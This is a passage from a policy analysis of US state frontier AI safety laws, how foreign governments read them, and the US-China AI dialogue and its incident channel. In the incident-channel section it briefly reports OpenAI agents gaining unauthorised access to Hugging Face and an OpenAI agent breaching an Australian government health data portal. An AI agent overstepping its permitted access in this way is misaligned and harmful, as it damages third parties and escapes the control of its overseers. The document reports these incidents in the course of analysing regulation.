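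Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23 to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, by 39 percent to 35 percent with most votes counted. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Bores's chance of winning, as estimated by prediction markets, rose from 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 percent the day before the vote, so its attacks may have helped him by making him better known.

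The result is weak evidence that voters rejected AI regulation. Lasher promised not to take instructions from the AI companies and supported a national moratorium on building data centers, so no candidate wanted to leave the industry alone. The result is equally weak evidence that voters cared about catastrophic risk, which Bores emphasised more than Lasher did.

The timing of the spending matters more than the totals in judging Bores's motives, because opposition to his bill is evidence of them only if he expected it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Leading the Future joined the race that November, so Bores may not have known how much money would be spent against him. His later conduct is better evidence, because he could have dropped the subject but instead campaigned for mandatory safety testing and a possible "kill switch" for dangerous AI. Even then, he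 was attracting more than twice as much money in support as in opposition.

Other legislators could draw either conclusion from this. Leading the Future seemed to be copying Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent over $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024 as a warning to others. Brown lost that year, but he won a Senate seat in 2026 after making data centers central to his campaign. A politician who opposes the AI industry now risks an expensive race, but may not be outspent.

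### Advocacy groups

If the state laws mainly expressed the concern of advocacy groups, they would cover subjects the public had not specifically demanded, use similar wording in different states, and contain most of what the groups wanted. The record fits the first two of these predictions.

California's official analysis names Economic Security California Action as the source of SB 53, and Encode also helped draft it. In Illinois, the advocacy group Secure AI recommended some of the amendments. These groups' involvement probably explains why legislators also took up weapons and loss of control when they could have stopped at chatbots and deepfakes. In *SB 53* (2025), staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection similarly traced the concern to experts rather than constituents, writing that SB 1047 had been about "potential catastrophic harms that many experts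 have warned of".

The groups had much less control over the result. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's audits and release ban, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called it a "weaker sequel" to the earlier bill. The groups would have kept both provisions if they had written the laws alone.

The votes still mean something despite the involvement of outside groups. Such groups bring many bills to California's legislators, and the technology industry lobbies against them with far more money. The three laws still had to win majorities in six legislative chambers. But an analyst should treat them as related evidence, because the same network of experts and advocates promoted them and each state borrowed from the others.

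### Governors and attorneys general

If the governors had been the main source of the concern, they would have asked for these bills or tried to make them stricter. Instead, Newsom vetoed the first bill, which Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom’s Tech Ties With AI Bill* described as "wildly popular" with the public. Hochul cut the penalties in the second, the RAISE Act, by 90 percent. She also endorsed Lasher over the act's sponsor, though she had obvious personal reasons to support Lasher, her former policy director.

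JB Pritzker of Illinois has the best record of the three. His emergency management agency suggested amendments to SB 315, and he signed the only one of these laws that requires audits. But he promoted it as proof that Illinois was a "national leader in setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). Newsom's office had described SB 53 similarly. Both men are possible presidential candidates, and a law presented as good for both safety and growth is useful to a candidate whether or not he worries about AI.

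Attorneys general did not initiate these laws. None is known to have enforced SB 53 by early December 2026, and the other two laws had not yet taken effect. Attorneys general do seem concerned about reckless testing, but this became visible only after the Hugging Face attack, and California's lawsuit over the attack relies on older laws.

The attorneys general's actions are still informative to a foreign observer because so many of them are Republicans. About fifteen Republican attorneys general, including those of Iowa and Texas, told OpenAI to preserve evidence about the attack. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both of those offices in November. If the new attorneys general pursue the matter, that will be less surprising, and so less informative, than if their Republican predecessors had.

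### Developers

A law that mainly expressed developers' concern would resemble what they already did, and they would have asked for it early. SB 53 does resemble existing practice, since the large developers already published safety frameworks, but OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill until Newsom signed it.

OpenAI later changed its position and endorsed SB 315, calling it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. By then two states had legislated, and a third similar law would have added little work apart from the audits. TechNet objected to the audits, arguing that private auditors would make subjective judgments without a national standard.

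Anthropic has been more consistent. It gave SB 1047 cautious approval in 2024, supported SB 53 in 2025, and recommended amendments to Illinois's bill in 2026. It also indirectly funds the network that spent the most on Bores. This is costly enough to suggest the company takes the risk seriously. But it also has a commercial motive, since a law that makes every large developer test its models prevents rivals from saving money by skipping the tests.

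Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was funding the campaign against Bores. A foreign official will find no single industry position on frontier laws. Developers had a lot of influence over how strict the laws were, but probably very little over whether states passed any.

### Whether three states can represent the country

People who treat the state laws as evidence about the whole United States can point out that majorities in both parties want more regulation and that most of the duties in the House's FRONTIER Act come from the state laws. Companies also have to follow the three laws wherever they are based. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the laws have created "a de facto national compliance standard".

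Developers' nationwide compliance is the least useful of these facts. They comply because they cannot afford to leave three such large markets, so a foreign government cannot infer from their compliance what people in Ohio or Texas want. The FRONTIER Act is better evidence, though its Republican sponsors also wanted preemption, and the House has not passed it. Although state policies often become federal law, many never do.

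The polls support one point in the national argument well, that a president who opposes AI regulation does so against most voters' wishes. In the October ABC poll, two-thirds of adults, including 54 percent of Republicans, said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Americans support international cooperation much less. When Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters from May 15 to 18, about 6 in 10 Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries on AI, but about 6 in 10 Republicans wanted the United States to act independently. Most Americans in the CBS poll also thought the country had to develop AI faster than China. So a voter who wants Congress to restrain OpenAI may still oppose a treaty that would do the same.

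Skeptics reply that the laws show what one party's activists want. They note that the laws come from three Democratic states with about a fifth of the country's population, that the same groups promoted them, and that two of the three governors may be running for president.

Partisanship cannot explain the whole pattern. Democrats fully controlled 16 states in the first half of 2026, and only three of those had enacted a frontier law by the end of the year. If opposing President Trump were enough, many more should have done so. The first bill passed California's legislature while Joe Biden was president, and dozens of Republicans voted for the latest bill. A governor who wants to be president signs bills he expects future voters to like. His signature is therefore some evidence of how he reads public opinion, although he probably pays most attention to Democratic primary voters.

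The skeptics are right that the evidence comes from too narrow a range of states. That may soon change, because Democrats won full control of six more states in November. If several of them pass frontier AI laws in 2027, the concern is probably common among Democratic politicians. If Utah or another Republican state passes one, it will be hard to call the concern partisan.

### Which senders the evidence supports

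The evidence of concern is strongest for the few legislators who wrote the bills and the experts and advocates who worked with them. They chose to work on catastrophic risk when more popular subjects were available, kept going after a veto, and asked for stronger laws than they got. Most of their colleagues were willing to support them while risking little themselves. The governors were willing to sign if the duties were light enough, though the governor of Illinois accepted somewhat heavier ones.

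Voters wanted AI regulated, which gave legislators permission to act, but they had not asked for anything like SB 53 when legislators wrote it. By autumn 2026, most voters worried about losing control of AI.

The earlier worked example treated a state's voters and legislators as one sender, but an analyst would do better to separate them. Suppose that a state passes a frontier AI law with probability 0.30 if at least one legislator is determined to regulate catastrophic risk, and 0.03 if none is. The ratio is 10, so passage would raise her belief that the state has such a legislator from 0.50 to 0.91. Suppose also that the probability of passage is 0.40 if voters are specifically worried about catastrophe, and 0.25 if they only want AI regulated in some way. That ratio is 1.6, so passage would raise her belief that voters are specifically worried only from 0.50 to 0.62. To draw a more confident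 conclusion about voters, she would have to rely on the polls.

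## What foreign governments and experts have made of the split

In October 2026, a Chinese state media account passed on the idea that California could cooperate with China on AI before Washington was ready to. Researchers at Chinese universities had already used SB 53 as a model for Chinese rules. Meanwhile, Beijing was discussing AI risk with the US administration, which wanted to stop states from regulating AI.

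### California in the Chinese press

On October 2, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), which drew on a conversation with Jerry McNerney, a California state senator. McNerney thought federal cooperation with China might be slow, but that California could go first, build trust and an institutional framework, and then gradually extend them. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, republished the article and wrote in its summary that California might be the first to break the deadlock.

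This reading of the split comes from an American, and the account lost nothing by publishing it. An editor could have chosen it because Beijing sees California as a useful partner or because it makes the White House look out of touch, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese officials believe. The ban on state treaties also limits McNerney's plan, although California could sign a non-binding agreement, as it did with China's science ministry on clean technology in 2017.

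The article suggested three subjects for American and Chinese negotiators to discuss in November: what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control; which incidents each side must report to the other, how quickly, and what happens if it fails to; and how to give more countries a voice. California and New York have already settled much of the first two for their own developers. The article does not mention their laws, even though one of them is from McNerney's own state.

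Other Chinese comment that autumn was about federal policy or the talks themselves. On November 12, China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused the United States of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. Both policies are federal, so the complaint doesn't depend on state AI laws. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published by the Chinese news outlet Caixin, proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. American legislators have argued about that since SB 1047, and negotiators who took up Abiri's proposal could borrow from several American texts.

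### SB 53 as a standard for China

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends that China adopt the central idea of the state laws. Every frontier developer in China would have a "frontier safety policy", a document that specifies levels of dangerous ability and the precautions the company will take if a model reaches them. SB 53 calls a similar document a frontier AI framework. Four of the paper's six authors are at Chinese universities.

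They base their argument on China's existing system for handling emergencies. A national plan published in February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides emergency response into four phases: preparing, watching for early signs, containing the damage, and rebuilding. Safety policies would help with the first phase because companies would choose their precautions in advance. Regular tests for dangerous abilities would help with the second.

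China already makes companies register many public-facing AI models and pass a security assessment before release. The national standard for these assessments covers 31 risks, mostly about content, discrimination, commercial fairness and individual rights. Zhang and colleagues would also require a company to keep a safety policy among the documents it needs for approval, and its model to pass tests for catastrophic risk. This would be stricter than SB 53, which does not require a model to pass any test.

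They also use SB 53 to help define an AI catastrophe, which they expect to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, a threshold they consider consistent with both SB 53 and the most severe tier of China's natural disaster plan. They suggest that Chinese regulators could let companies choose their own danger thresholds "in the spirit of SB53", or prescribe the precautions themselves.

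Zhang and colleagues mention the conflict between the states and the White House only briefly. They write that preempting state AI bills generally requires an act of Congress, despite the president's December 2025 order, citing an analysis by Bullock, an American lawyer. They were evidently confident enough in the state laws to present them, alongside the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as evidence of "emerging global convergence".

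That is a fair description of the rules that large American developers follow. But it would mislead a Chinese official who took it to include the federal government, because the White House's March framework would have removed most of these duties. The paper is also the work of researchers, not a statement of Chinese policy, and two of them had support from British organisations that fund work on AI safety and governance.

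### Whether the comparison works in both directions

A Chinese law at least as strong as SB 53 could also help persuade Americans that Beijing is serious about AI safety. Chinese leaders often call for international cooperation on the issue, but American officials can easily dismiss these calls while Chinese companies disclose so little. Zhang and colleagues note that three Chinese companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, and none had done so. Eight of the 20 signatories had broken this promise, so it was not only a Chinese problem. A binding law could be more convincing because it would impose extra work on Chinese developers while they were trying to catch up with American ones.

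The reverse argument, that SB 53 should persuade Beijing that the United States is serious, does not hold. A Chinese law would be national, and the government that passed it would also negotiate with Washington and carry out any agreement, whereas California's legislature can do neither for the United States.

In the earlier worked example, a state law raised the analyst's belief that the administration was concerned from 0.40 to only 0.43. Suppose an American analyst also assigns a probability of 0.40 that the Chinese government is concerned. She thinks a concerned Chinese government would pass a frontier law with probability 0.40 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.10. The likelihood ratio is 4, so if the law passed, her belief would rise to 0.73.

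She could be overestimating that ratio. Beijing already imposes demanding rules on what AI models may output, and it might welcome another way to supervise its technology companies even if it did not fear catastrophe. If she raised the second probability to 0.25, the ratio would fall to 1.6 and her belief would reach only 0.52.

An American state law has an advantage in another respect. The Chinese leadership could quietly stop enforcing its own law, and no opposition party or independent court could force it to resume. President Trump spent most of 2026 opposing state regulation of AI developers, but SB 53 is still in force. Beijing can therefore learn something from SB 53 about what the president has been unable to prevent, though little about what he wants.

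### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in the United States in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the discussion, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

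At a summit in Washington later that week, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the accounts the two governments published, which are almost identical.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
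| Purpose | To exchange views on SI's risks and benefits | To exchange views on AI's risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| New channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*) and continued to write "artificial intelligence". Even this minor disagreement over a name is a reason to be careful with one side's account of a private conversation.

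Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. Either leader could therefore abandon it with few consequences.

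The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that before Shenzhen, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The two governments scheduled their next dialogue for November 27, but it is unclear whether it took place.

The governments' announcements of the dialogue do not mention state laws, and both of its leaders were national officials, but the subject Bessent proposed overlaps with those laws. SB 53 requires large developers to publish risk summaries, which Chinese officials can read without asking Washington and could compare with whatever American negotiators describe as best practice.

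### How state laws could affect the incident channel

State laws could matter more to the new US-China incident channel than the announcements suggest. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to warn each other about. China already requires some incident reporting. The United States has no comparable federal requirement, so California's is the closest substitute in force.

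California's system would probably miss incidents in which an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources, a kind that Triolo thinks would be likely to trigger a warning. OpenAI's agents did this when they attacked Hugging Face, and the state decided the company did not have to report it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an agent entered a Chinese hospital's network without hurting anyone, SB 53 might not require the developer to tell anybody, and the White House might have nothing to pass on.

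Even if a developer filed a report, it would first go to California's emergency office. A federal official would then have to learn of it, decide that it met the agreed threshold and contact Beijing. By mid-November, the governments had not publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would simplify this by requiring developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours under federal law. Congress could make the president's agreement with China more useful by adopting and strengthening a duty that states introduced.

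### What Beijing's willingness to talk shows

Beijing has to deal with whoever controls American diplomacy, so it would talk to this administration whether or not it thought state AI laws mattered. The dialogue therefore does not show that Beijing is indifferent to the president's opposition to those laws, or that it trusts him on catastrophic risk.

China also has reasons to talk that don't depend on the president's concern. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power network, Chinese officials would want to know quickly that it was not a deliberate attack. They may also hope that cooperation on AI will help them in the trade negotiations, which the same officials conduct. The talks therefore provide almost no evidence of how Beijing has interpreted the split.

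A government can oppose regulation at home and still discuss AI risk abroad. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He also called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep it under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The two governments could disagree about regulation and still agree to warn each other of incidents.

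The president's opposition to regulation would be a much bigger obstacle if Beijing asked for limits on what American developers may train or release. If he agreed to such limits, he would need a way to make companies comply, and so far he has preferred voluntary measures such as September's White House accord. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that a grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times. Chan thought Trump had become more willing to hold talks because he believed America was ahead of China.

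### Three questions a foreign government may ask

A foreign government may want to know whether the current administration cares about catastrophic risk. State laws are little help in judging this, as the worked example showed, and the president's campaign against them is stronger evidence that he does not. The dialogue offers better tests. If Bessent's team proposed a clear definition of an incident and gave the channel permanent technical staff, it would be spending time and money on the problem. If the talks produced only more statements about keeping humans in control, other governments would have little reason to change their minds.

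A government that fears an accident caused by an American model may care less about the president's beliefs than about whether American companies will be restrained. State laws are most useful to a government with this concern. SB 53 binds large developers whatever the president thinks, and anyone abroad can read their safety frameworks and see when a company weakens one. But the law restrains companies only modestly and is unlikely to slow American AI development much. It doesn't prohibit dangerous releases, and the state has yet to enforce it in court.

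How much a government needs state laws for this purpose depends on its own power over American companies. The European Union can regulate those that sell AI models in its market. Zhang and colleagues explain that the EU's code of practice calls for safety frameworks before release and for reports within two days of an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with binding European law. China has much less power over American developers that do not offer their models there, so it has more reason to pay attention to what California requires of them.

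A government considering a long-term agreement also has to ask whether the next American president would keep it. State laws help somewhat to answer this, because they show that many Democratic politicians, and some Republicans, will vote for duties on frontier developers. A future president who wanted to keep such an agreement would therefore find allies. But the laws are poor evidence that 67 senators would approve a treaty, or that a president who disliked an executive agreement would stay in it.

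State laws could, however, preserve part of an agreement that a president abandoned. Suppose the United States and China agreed to require their developers to report losses of control and to share the serious cases with each other. If a later president withdrew, American companies would still have to send California, New York and Illinois whatever reports those states' laws required, unless Congress had preempted the laws. American developers would remain under some supervision, but nobody would have to report serious cases to China, so it would lose the warnings it had made the agreement to get.
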